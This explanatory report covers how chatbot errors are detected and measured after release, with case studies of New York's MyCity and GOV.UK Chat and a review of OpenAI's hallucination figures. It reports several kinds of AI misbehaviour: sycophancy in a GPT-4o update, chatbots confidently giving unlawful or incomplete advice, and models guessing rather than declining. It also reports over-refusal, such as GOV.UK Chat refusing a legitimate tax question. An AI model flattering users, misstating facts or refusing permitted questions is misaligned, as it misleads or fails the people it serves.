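Live use therefore exposed within a few days the flattery that the tests had missed. Users can notice flattery fairly easily, especially after several replies, but they may never suspect that a date is invented or that an answer rests on an unstated assumption.

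Before the rollback, OpenAI used its hallucination tests mostly to track progress, not to block releases. Afterward, it committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when live comparisons look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early and publish known limitations with each update.

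In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that users tire of. But users who never discover that an answer was wrong may stay satisfied with it indefinitely.

### Errors that users do not notice

Suppose users rate 1,000 chatbot answers, of which 200 are wrong. They notice a quarter of the errors and give those 50 answers a thumbs-down. They also give a thumbs-down to 40 correct answers that they didn't want to hear, for a total of 90. If an update then makes the answers more fluent and users notice only a tenth of the errors, the total falls to 60, so the ratings improve even though the chatbot is wrong just as often.

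Fluent wording seems to make up for errors when users rate chatbots. According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, the university's communication scientists found that users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. The two systems differed in both style and accuracy, so the result does not mean that users are indifferent to accuracy. But an operator who compared the two by ratings alone would have no reason to choose the accurate one.

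A friendly manner can have a similar effect. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that a more conversational chatbot weakened users' usual reservations about machines, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong" (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Tools for verifying the answers could make users more sceptical.

Confident wording had mixed effects in a study of 24 people at Aalborg University. Participants found a chatbot more believable when it sounded confident, and were more likely to make it their main source. But some lost trust when it seemed too sure of itself, and some thought it more honest when it admitted uncertainty. The study was too small to show which reaction is more common, but a chatbot trained on average ratings would learn to suit the majority.

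### Who checks an answer

Analysis Group (2026) describes a literature review that separates three things researchers often confuse. Scepticism means recognising that an answer is wrong or may need checking. Verification means checking it, which a sceptical user may still not bother to do. Reliance means using the answer to make a decision.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded who verified a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with the chatbot's answer already shown. Three of the six answers, chosen at random, were wrong. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognised themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants.

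Participants could question the chatbot further, click a web search button or use any other source, while a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Checking was mainly a personal habit, with 82 people visiting websites other than AI tools for every question and 63 doing so for none. Whether the chatbot's answer was wrong made no detectable difference to whether they checked it. People who trusted chatbots were much less likely to look at other websites, and people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were more likely to.

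About half the participants saw answers in a warm style, with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!" The study's estimate implies that this style roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer. The style had no detectable effect on how often people chose the right answer, perhaps because those who rejected the chatbot's answer often picked another wrong option.

Visiting ordinary websites did not improve accuracy, perhaps partly because of the questions used. Yazan and colleagues wrote most of the questions to have confusing or conflicting sources, and they used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. A search could therefore have seemed to confirm the error. People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate overall, but this difference was clear only when the chatbot's answer was right. Consulting a second AI tool may therefore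 have reassured people more than it helped them find errors.

People probably check less in everyday use than the participants did, because the participants had a search button on every page, earned a small bonus for accuracy and knew that the extension was recording their visits. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* describes experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave in which people tended to accept ChatGPT's answers even when the answers were wrong.

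A thumbs-up from a user who usually checks answers is better evidence that an answer is true than one from a user who never checks, but the two look identical in the data. Recording clicks on the chatbot's own links would not help much to distinguish them, since those links accounted for only 1% of visits to non-AI pages in Yazan and colleagues' experiment.

### Rephrasings and corrections

Users also give feedback in their next message. Someone who asks "Who played Annie?" and then "Who played Annie in the 1982 film?" has indicated that the first answer wasn't the one they wanted and which detail the first question lacked. An operator could use such rephrasings to find questions that its chatbot tends to misread. Rephrasing gives the operator this information without extra effort from the user, but only after the user notices the misunderstanding.

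In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 real conversations. More than half of these messages contained feedback, mostly negative. Users rephrased their request, said the answer was wrong, explained how to correct it or asked for something it had left out.

Praise was rare. In one of the two collections of conversations, many of the requests that led to praise came from users who were trying to make the model break its safety rules, and they praised it to encourage harmful answers. Feedback was also hard to detect automatically. With the team's improved instructions, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback messages that people had identified, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

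Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints could improve training. They had GPT-4o-mini write new replies to requests that had drawn a complaint, with or without access to the complaint, and trained two small, older models on the results. Including the complaint improved scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions. It lowered scores in all four on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, with the largest drop from 51.7 to 31.8. They suggest that WildBench's requests may already be clear, and that a model trained to infer unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

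Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that feedback is more useful than such results suggest. They deliberately put errors into good replies. In one example, they removed the word "inactive" from a command to delete inactive accounts from a database, so that it would have deleted every account. They then had two models try to improve the faulty replies, with and without simulated feedback, and repeated the test with real conversations and real feedback.

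| Replies | Model | Problem resolved without feedback | Problem resolved with feedback | Judge preferred the only successful revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors added on purpose | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Errors added on purpose | Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real conversations | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

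The last column covers the cases where only the revision written with feedback resolved the problem. A model judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, often failed to prefer that revision. An operator who relied on such a judge might wrongly conclude that feedback was not worth collecting.

The judge compared the revisions using the user's request without the feedback, so in real conversations it may have lacked information about what the user wanted. Liu and colleagues found a similar effect in one collection when they scored replies with a reward model. Replies written with the feedback won 19% of comparisons when the reward model was given only the original request and 48% when it was also given the feedback. Missing information is a weaker explanation where errors were added on purpose, because those errors made the reply itself wrong.

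The gains in real conversations are also less certain than they appear in the table. A revision counted as successful if it addressed the user's complaint, but the user may have been mistaken. A chatbot that abandoned a correct answer because a user objected would pass, even though OpenAI withdrew its update because of this kind of agreement. The automatic decisions matched human labels well for errors added on purpose (kappa 0.81), but only weakly for real conversations (0.24). The experiment revised individual replies and did not retrain a model, so it does not overturn Liu and colleagues' training results.

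Some feedback applies only to the person who gives it. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the correction is right for that user but would be a poor default for everyone else. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to filter out such cases, and it classified only 47.9% of the feedback as applicable to all users who asked the same question. Without a filter, training could make a chatbot apply one user's preference to others who don't share it.

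Simpler signals are easier to collect but harder to interpret. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) treated a chatbot's message as better if the user replied to it, or replied at length. That may suit casual conversation, but in customer support a satisfied user may leave without replying, while an angry one writes a long objection.

### Expert review

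Experts can find factual errors that users don't recognise. The University of Groningen's *New framework verifies AI-generated chatbot answers* (2026) reports that an employee at the Dutch company AFAS checked each chatbot-written answer before it went to the customer. Checking answers before they are sent protects the customer who asked, while a later review can help only later customers. These checks take staff time, so AFAS and the university developed a program that imitates how experts judge the answers.

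Operators with more traffic can review a sample, though they may miss rare errors. If a particular false policy appears in one conversation in 1,000, a random sample of 500 conversations has about a 39% chance of including it. Reviewers could find more errors by also reading conversations in which the user gave a thumbs-down or rephrased a question. They would still need the random sample, because 150 of the 200 errors in the example of 1,000 rated answers received no thumbs-down.

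DoorDash reported a 90% reduction in hallucinations after redesigning its prompt. This is the closest thing to a measured gain from expert review. Reviewers had found the problem, but the redesign and testing also contributed to the reduction.

Experts make mistakes too, as T-Tech's check of its own staff suggested, so a correction should come with a source. A second person can then verify the correction, and the operator can see whether to change the chatbot or an outdated help article. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results support using corrections, but their study did not test whether adding sources makes corrections more reliable. A source also cannot show what a user meant by an ambiguous question.

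### Learning from outcomes when to ask

Ratings of single replies can discourage clarifying questions, because a question provides nothing useful until the user answers it. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024), Herlihy, Neville and colleagues argue that people who rate training examples often see only one reply and may prefer an attempted answer. They used a model-based classifier and found that more than 23% of 600 requests to an open chatbot project lacked information essential to a good answer. One such request was "A friend of mine barely talks to me anymore and I don't know why." GPT-4 usually answered these requests directly.

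Their remedy scores the result of the whole conversation. It labels each past chatbot reply by strategy, such as answering directly, covering many possibilities or asking up to three questions. When a new request arrives, the program finds the five most similar past requests and averages the final scores for each strategy. It instructs the chatbot to use the strategy with the highest average. For example, if direct answers averaged 0.4 and clarifying questions averaged 0.7, the chatbot would ask clarifying questions. This method doesn't require retraining the language model.

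Herlihy and colleagues tested this with simulated users who wanted recommendations. Each user had up to four requirements but might mention only some of them, and the score measured how well the recommendations met all of them. The method scored higher than GPT-4's default behaviour when requests were incomplete, and the gain was largest when the most information was missing. On complete requests it did about as well as the default. It was only slightly better than a fixed instruction to ask about important missing details, which requires no past conversations.

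These results are now dated, and the simulation was easier than real use would be. The simulated users answered questions truthfully and never left because a question annoyed them. An operator could use ratings of whole conversations as the score, but those would again measure satisfaction. Records of what happened next, such as whether a customer returned with the same problem, would be better evidence where they exist.

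The researchers could also work out what every strategy would have achieved for each past request. Real records show only what followed the reply the chatbot gave. If it almost never asked questions, the records contain little evidence of whether asking would have helped. To find out, the operator would have to make the chatbot ask in some conversations where it would normally answer, and then check whether those users got what they needed.

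## Official monitoring guidance and two government chatbots

Official guidance on monitoring chatbots includes many of the checks that companies such as DoorDash already use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its main advice, the Generative AI Profile, in July 2024. It covers twelve risks, including confabulation, which NIST defines as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content". This definition is close to the meaning of confident error and broader than the way Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation".

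The profile's actions are voluntary, although *Confabulation and Hallucination Risk* (Leung, 2026) calls them requirements. The European Union's AI Act does impose legal duties, but only for systems it classes as high-risk.

| Subject | NIST profile (advice) | EU AI Act, high-risk systems (law, not yet in application) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Set minimum results for a "go" or "no-go" decision | Test against measures and thresholds chosen in advance |
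| Live answers | Monitor regularly, including for confabulation | Collect and analyse performance data for the system's lifetime |
| Incidents | Record errors and near misses | Report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days, and keep logs for at least six months |
| User reports | Collect and evaluate what users report | Organisations using the system must tell its provider about risks they find |
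| Withdrawal | Set criteria for switching the system off | Suspend use if the system appears to endanger health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Responsibility | Document who does what | Assign oversight to trained people with the authority to act |

The profile does not set an acceptable error rate or a number of live answers to review, so each organisation has to choose its own. The profile's post-release actions, listed in myctrl.tools' *Manage 4*, also include working with outside researchers and considering whether to measure users' sentiment.

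### The EU's monitoring duties

Most of the EU duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The provider must write a post-market monitoring plan and follow it for as long as the system is in use. The duties were due to begin in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others, but an amendment postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and decisions on public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

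Most general chatbots fall outside these duties because the Act classifies systems by their intended use. A system that a public authority uses to assess a person's eligibility for benefits would be high-risk, but a chatbot that explains benefit rules to anyone who asks normally would not. Other parts of the Act do cover general chatbots. For example, users must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine, and providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents. A wrong answer about tax would rarely count as a serious incident, which means something like a death, major damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights.

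### What the guidance leaves open

In March 2026 NIST published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report on how organisations monitor AI after release. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops, which included about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The report surveys problems and does not give instructions. It describes validated methods as "nascent" and finds no trusted standards for monitoring. One participant commented, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Another did not know what an organisation should do after detecting an anomaly.

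US federal agencies have firmer rules. Rao and colleagues point to the monitoring requirements in a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. These requirements bind federal agencies but not cities or private companies.

Live output is worth reviewing because tests before release can underestimate errors. The UK Home Office, for example, uses AI to summarise asylum cases. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by the campaign group Open Rights Group, reports that spot checks of live summaries found higher error rates than the pilot had. It also reports that Home Office experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. This tool is not a chatbot, but a chatbot's operator could make the same mistake of relying on a pilot.

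### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City released a chatbot for business owners in October 2023 as part of a digital project called MyCity. The city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages", according to THE CITY's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). About five months later, THE CITY and another news organisation, The Markup, reported that businesses could break the law by following the chatbot's answers.

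The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) describes several of the errors. The chatbot said that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. It also said that shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids, and it failed to give the correct minimum wage. When The Markup asked whether landlords had to accept tenants on rental assistance, the chatbot said they did not. Quartz pointed out that, according to the city's own website, refusing such tenants had been illegal since 2008, with some exceptions.

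These questions included enough detail for the chatbot to answer them correctly. The correct rule on rental assistance was also not hard to find, so comparing the chatbot's answer with the city's website could have caught that error before a landlord saw it.

The city kept the chatbot online. Mayor Eric Adams admitted that its answers were "wrong in some areas" but argued that it would improve with use, according to the Associated Press report *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (Fortune, 2024). Within days the city had added the warning "Do not use its responses as legal or professional advice". The warning undercut the service's purpose, since business owners used it to find out what the law required. It also relied on users to check the answers, which many people do not do.

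The magazine Entrepreneur tested the chatbot about six months after its launch and found several inaccuracies. Readers of The Markup also kept getting bad answers after the first report. The city later improved some answers and appeared to restrict the questions the chatbot would accept. These tests date from the chatbot's early months, so they do not show how much the changes helped.

Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced in January 2026 that the city would shut the chatbot down. A member of his transition team had read the news reports and suggested the shutdown as a way to save money. Mamdani called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. It was offline by 4 February, about 22 months after the first reports. The shutdown therefore came from a new mayor looking for savings, not from the chatbot exceeding an error limit the city had set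 in advance.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had listed the case in its public database of AI incidents in March 2024 as *NYC MyCity Chatbot Gives Dangerous, Illegal Advice to Businesses* (2024). The listing made the problem easier for other operators to find, but it did not oblige New York to act. Participants in NIST's workshops also complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. A chatbot with the same faults in a city without such persistent reporters might never appear in the database.

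### The trials of GOV.UK Chat

The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) tested its chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, for more than two years before making it widely available. The chatbot answers questions about tax, benefits, visas and other public services using passages retrieved from GOV.UK, the government's website, and links to the pages.

| Stage | Users | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invited users, late 2023 | Hundreds | Not stated |
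| Website pilot, from 2024 | 10,136 | 23,838 |
| Four-week app pilot, 2025 | 641 | 2,670 |
| First seven weeks in the public app, 2026 | More than 7,800 | More than 15,000 |

In the first trial, nearly 70% of users found the answers useful. But Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reported that accuracy was too low for an official site and that the chatbot had hallucinated in a few cases. Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes some users as trusting the answers too much, believing that answers from GOV.UK could not be wrong or that they would notice any mistake.

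GOV.UK Chat's accuracy later rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, according to the Government Digital Service (GDS) in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Subject experts and automated tools scored the answers, counting one as accurate only if it met all the standards for published guidance. Many of the answers marked inaccurate were therefore incomplete rather than false. GDS did not break the figure down by topic or by how much harm an error could do.

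The same post reports that 73% of surveyed app users found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. GDS analysed only 45 survey responses in the app study, and the percentages match 33 and 29 people. With so few responses, each figure could easily be ten points too high or too low, and the rise from "nearly 70%" in 2023 to 73% may be due to chance.

### Questions that GOV.UK Chat cannot answer

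During the website pilot, staff noticed that some users got no answer because the chatbot could not confidently answer their question as phrased. GDS then enabled the chatbot to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous requests. It now answers 88% of the questions within its scope, but GDS gave no earlier figure, so the effect of this change is unknown.

If the 90% accuracy figure covers only answered questions, 100 questions within scope would produce about 79 accurate answers, 9 inaccurate or incomplete ones and 12 without an answer. Coverage would be 88% and selective risk about 10%. At those rates, the first 15,000 questions from the public would have produced up to 1,300 inaccurate or incomplete answers.

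The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains how the system handles other difficult questions. The model first classifies each request, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that can be answered from government guidance. If the guidance covers only part of a question, the chatbot gives a partial answer and points to the most relevant pages. One guardrail blocks unsuitable questions and another checks each answer before the user sees it.

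These checks also limit how fast the chatbot can answer. An answer takes 10.7 seconds on average, and users in a test were more satisfied when answers came faster. GDS is considering showing the first part of an answer while the model writes the rest, but it would have to redesign some of the guardrails.

Refusals can frustrate users with reasonable questions. A writer for the consumer organisation Which? asked the chatbot how to reduce inheritance tax and got no answer after several attempts. On the third attempt, the chatbot said its answer might have been "unclear or misleading", or might have amounted to advice, and suggested rephrasing the question, which did not help.

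### Errors found after the launch

GDS made the chatbot available in the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 without publicity, and officially launched it on 14 May. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that the chatbot performed as well in the weeks between as it had in the recent pilot. People outside GDS soon found mistakes in its answers.

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group tested the chatbot that month. In *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), the group praises a full and correct answer about tax on bank interest. But when the testers asked about giving a house to a sister, the chatbot said no capital gains tax would be due. Tax rules generally treat such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe tax.

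Another of the group's questions left out a fact needed to answer it. It asked whether a person with a £33,000 pension had to repay the money they had received towards heating. The answer began, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." That is right if the pension is the person's only income, but people with a total taxable income over £35,000 have to repay, including someone with this pension and another £3,000 of taxable income. The answer later suggested checking total income, but a hurried reader might stop at "No". The chatbot could have avoided the problem by stating the condition first or asking about other income.

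Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service* recounts a similar case reported by The Times. Someone asked whether they would still qualify for tax-free childcare if their income rose from £99,000 to £100,000. The chatbot reportedly replied that they would, because no upper limit affected them at that level. The scheme excludes people whose adjusted net income is over £100,000, so the conclusion may have been right for someone with exactly that amount. But a few pounds of bank interest could make it wrong, and the chatbot did not mention this.

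The tax expert Dan Neidle told The Times that GOV.UK Chat's answers on tax were misleading. The department responsible for the chatbot disputed this, telling National Technology News that the chatbot had answered Neidle's questions appropriately (*UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*). By GDS's own standard, though, an answer that leaves out a decisive income limit should probably count as inaccurate.

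All of this is consistent with the 90% figure. If one answer in ten is flawed, someone who asks 20 questions has about an 88% chance of finding at least one flaw. The tax group thought accuracy on its questions was below 90%, but it asked far fewer questions than GDS had and only about tax, where accuracy could be lower than the government-wide average.

In August the chatbot was still available only in the app, and *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), from the Government Digital Service (GDS), still called it "experimental". GDS had said in March that it would start testing ways to add the chatbot to the GOV.UK website later in the year.

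### How the two services compare with the guidance

Journalists found MyCity's errors after the city opened it to the public. Staff and invited experts found many problems with GOV.UK Chat during its trials, and outside testers found others within weeks of its official launch. Outsiders were useful in both cases because they knew the law on a particular subject and asked questions that would expose mistakes.

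GDS also did more of what NIST advises. In October 2025 DSIT, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, published a record of how GOV.UK Chat works, as UK government policy requires for many such tools. The record names the Director of Products and Services as the responsible official and states that GDS keeps questions and answers for 12 months. GDS monitors live conversations automatically and passes possible problems to people for review. Users can send feedback from a menu in the app.

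The record gives no error rate at which GDS would withdraw the chatbot, and in June 2026 it still described a four-week test with at most 2,000 users. The test questions and model answers behind the accuracy scores are not public, so outsiders cannot repeat the evaluation. GDS has at least published sample sizes, an accuracy rate and an answer rate, whereas the public evidence on MyCity consists mainly of individual wrong answers that journalists collected. Those answers show that MyCity made serious errors, but not how often.

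Correction can be slow even in a well-monitored service. GDS added clarifying questions between its two pilots but has ruled out fixes for individual questions because the chatbot covers so many subjects. An error about gifts of property may therefore remain until a general improvement happens to remove it. The tax group reported no correction when it updated its article on 9 June.

The user bears most of the risk. Which? explains that people who act on a wrong answer from GOV.UK Chat still owe the correct tax and may have to pay a penalty. Wrong advice from the tax authority can bind it, but only if the user's reliance on that advice was reasonable, which is hard to argue given the chatbot's repeated warnings. The tribunal in the Air Canada case gave the customer more protection.

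### Whether following the guidance reduces errors

Neither case shows that following the guidance reduces errors. GOV.UK Chat became more accurate while GDS was monitoring it closely, but GDS also revised the chatbot's search, prompts and guardrails. The model changed too, from OpenAI's GPT-4o in the website pilot, according to ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support*, to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in the app pilot. GDS credits the gain partly to better models. Comparing GOV.UK Chat with MyCity doesn't show whether the guidance worked either, because the two chatbots answered different questions and nobody scored them in the same way.

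The NIST profile suggests actions but does not measure their effect on error rates. An operator could measure part of that effect by having experts review a random sample of live answers in some subject areas but not others, correcting the errors they find, and later scoring new answers in both the reviewed and unreviewed areas. GDS already has the logs and reviewers for such a test, although any fix that improved the whole system would make the difference between the two sets of areas harder to detect.

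## How error rates in live use are measured, and how far they have fallen

OpenAI estimates how often ChatGPT gets facts wrong by having one model answer prompts that resemble real use and a second model check the answers. Most of its published figures therefore describe new answers written for a test, not the answers users received. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with GPT-5, describes the method in most detail.

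The prompts were representative of real ChatGPT conversations. Both the models being tested and the model checking their answers could search the web. The checking model picked out the factual claims in each answer and marked major and minor errors. People who judged the same claims independently agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the checking model tended to find more real errors than the people did.

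OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the report, gives these results:

| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning, its successor | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning, its successor | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |

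The share of answers with a major error fell by 78% for the reasoning model and by 44% for the faster one. The faster model also made about 16% fewer claims per answer than GPT-4o, so it had fewer chances to be wrong. The 25% disagreement between the checking model and people is larger than any error rate in the table, so the comparisons between models are more reliable than the rates themselves.

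### Errors per claim and per answer

A low error rate per claim can still mean that many answers contain an error. If an answer makes *n* independent claims and each has a probability *p* of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1% of claims are wrong, about 18% of answers with 20 claims contain at least one error. If 0.5% are wrong, about 10% do. At the 1% rate, a research report with 100 claims would have a 63% chance of containing at least one error.

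Real errors are not independent, since a model that misidentifies a person will probably get several facts about them wrong. Errors also differ in importance. GPT-5 with reasoning made about 7.5 claims per answer, so the formula predicts some error in about 29% of its answers. Only 4.8% of the answers had a major error, presumably because most of its errors were minor or occurred together.

### A baseline that moved

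OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with GPT-5.2 that December, again used representative prompts and a checking model with web access. It describes GPT-5.2 with reasoning as on par with its predecessors or slightly better. Aigazine, an online outlet, called the change a drop of 30% to 40% and gave these figures:

| Model, with reasoning | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error |
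|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

By these figures, GPT-5.2 made 27% fewer wrong claims than GPT-5 and gave 21% fewer answers with a major error. GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures. It did better than GPT-5 in a third set of figures, which stephenvantran.pages.dev's *GPT‑5.2* (2025) takes from Mashable. There the error rates, apparently without search, were 16.8% for GPT-5, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 and 10.9% for GPT-5.2.

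The GPT-5 row also differs from OpenAI's August results. Between August and December, GPT-5's share of wrong claims fell from 4.5% to 1.1%, while its share of answers with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. This may be partly because OpenAI compares new models with the latest versions of old ones. The prompts or the grading may also have changed. Comparing August's 4.5% with December's 0.8% therefore doesn't show that wrong claims fell by 82% in four months.

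A model's name also doesn't reliably identify its version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, distinguishes between July and August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were in use at the same time in different products.

The effect of search is easier to assess because OpenAI tested the same models with and without it. On requests for biographies, search reduced the share of wrong claims from 3.7% to 1.0% for GPT-5 with reasoning and from 24.2% to 5.7% for o3. These figures come from two OpenAI charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. The biographies were of notable people, who are well covered on the web, so search may help less with obscure subjects.

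### Conversations that users had flagged

In 2026, the reports for new models switched to a harder set of prompts, taken from conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on these prompts are expected to be much higher than in ordinary use. The rates are useful for comparing models but do not show how often ChatGPT is wrong in ordinary use.

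| New model | Compared with | Prompts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | Flagged by users | Claims 23% more likely to be correct; 3% fewer answers with an error |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | Flagged by users | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | Medicine, law, finance and similar | 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Flagged by users | "Substantially fewer" factual errors |
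| GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT | GPT-6 Sol | Flagged by users | Markedly fewer hallucinations |
| GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT | GPT-6 Sol | Other factual questions; hard medical, legal and financial ones | About the same |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) attributes the gap between 23% and 3% to GPT-5.5 making more claims per answer. Suppose the older model makes 10 claims per answer and gets 5% of them wrong, so that about 40% of its answers contain an error. If the newer model makes 13 claims per answer and gets 3.85% wrong, it gives the user more correct information, but about 40% of its answers still contain an error.

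The opposite may have happened with GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI describes its answers as "tighter", and a shorter answer contains fewer claims, both true and false. If the 52.5% drop is in the number of hallucinated claims and not their share of all claims, some of it may come from shorter answers.

Testing on flagged prompts can also exaggerate progress. Suppose an old and a new model each get 10% of prompts wrong, but their errors are unrelated. Users of the old model flag its errors. If the old model repeats those errors in the test, it fails on every flagged prompt, while the new model fails on about 10% of them. The new model then appears to make a tenth as many errors, although both are equally accurate overall. Real models share many errors, so the effect would be smaller. Its size also depends on how many flags came from the model used for comparison. One of the two measures for GPT-6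 Astra, whether it repeats the exact error that the user reported, seems especially prone to this problem.

According to *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT* (Schock, 2026), the November report on the chat version of GPT-6.2 found a clear improvement only on the flagged questions. OpenAI acknowledges in the report that the tests do not show how often errors occur in everyday use. The new model also refuses legitimate requests slightly more often. Free users did not have access to it at first, so its release would not have changed their error rate.

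OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives figures from an "internal hallucination benchmark" of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark probably measures false claims about what the model can do, rather than factual errors in general, because the announcement also says Astra is three times less likely to misstate its own capabilities, which matches the ratio of the two figures. Forlini's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (*Fortune*, 2026) traced how Astra's figure changed from 4.2% to 2% within hours of publication and then back again. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact set-up. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, pointed out that the system card does not give the number of test items.

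Anthropic's and Google's nearest equivalents use fixed sets of questions instead of samples of users' conversations. Anthropic's system cards report how many hard factual questions its models answer correctly, answer wrongly or decline to answer. Google's FACTS benchmarks measure how well models recall facts, use search and stick to supplied documents. Neither company's results can be compared with OpenAI's figures to show which company's chatbot makes fewer mistakes in use.

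### Errors on questions a model cannot answer

AA-Omniscience, a test by the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis, measures something different. It contains 6,000 difficult factual questions, which models answer without web search. Its hallucination rate is the share of questions answered wrongly out of all those the model did not answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined).

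The rate therefore measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer, not how often users receive a wrong answer. A separate index adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer.

A model can have the best accuracy and still rarely abstain. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it led AA-Omniscience with 53% accuracy but declined only about 6% of the questions. Its hallucination rate was 88%, meaning that it answered wrongly, instead of declining, on 88% of the questions it didn't get right. Those figures are a year old and several generations of models have followed, but the rates are calculated the same way for any model.

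OpenAI's SimpleQA results, also without search, show how much the choice of measure matters. The last two columns are calculated from the published shares of right and wrong answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong among attempts | Wrong among questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 55% | 40% | 5% | 42% | 89% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 46% | 100% |
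| GPT-5 mini with reasoning | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% | 33% |
| GPT-5 nano with reasoning | 11% | 31% | 58% | 74% | 35% |

GPT-5 has the highest accuracy and the lowest selective risk (the share of attempted answers that are wrong), but it scores far worse than the mini version on the AA-Omniscience measure. The larger model can answer more questions, so those it cannot answer are fewer and probably harder to recognise, and it nearly always guesses at them. The first column is more useful for choosing a chatbot to answer quiz questions, and the last for judging how often a chatbot guesses when it doesn't have the answer.

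The test also treats "I think it was 1912" and "It was 1912" as the same answer, so it measures whether a chatbot declines to answer but not whether it warns the user that an answer is uncertain.

### Audits by journalists and fact-checkers

Outside audits avoid the problem of a company grading its own product. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. Serious sourcing problems were the most common, appearing in 31% of answers.

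The journalists' 20% is close to the 20.6% that OpenAI measured for GPT-4o, which was still widely used at the time. This may be a coincidence, because the journalists tested four products, asked only about news and used their own standards. For example, a claim with a misleading citation could fail their audit but pass OpenAI's check.

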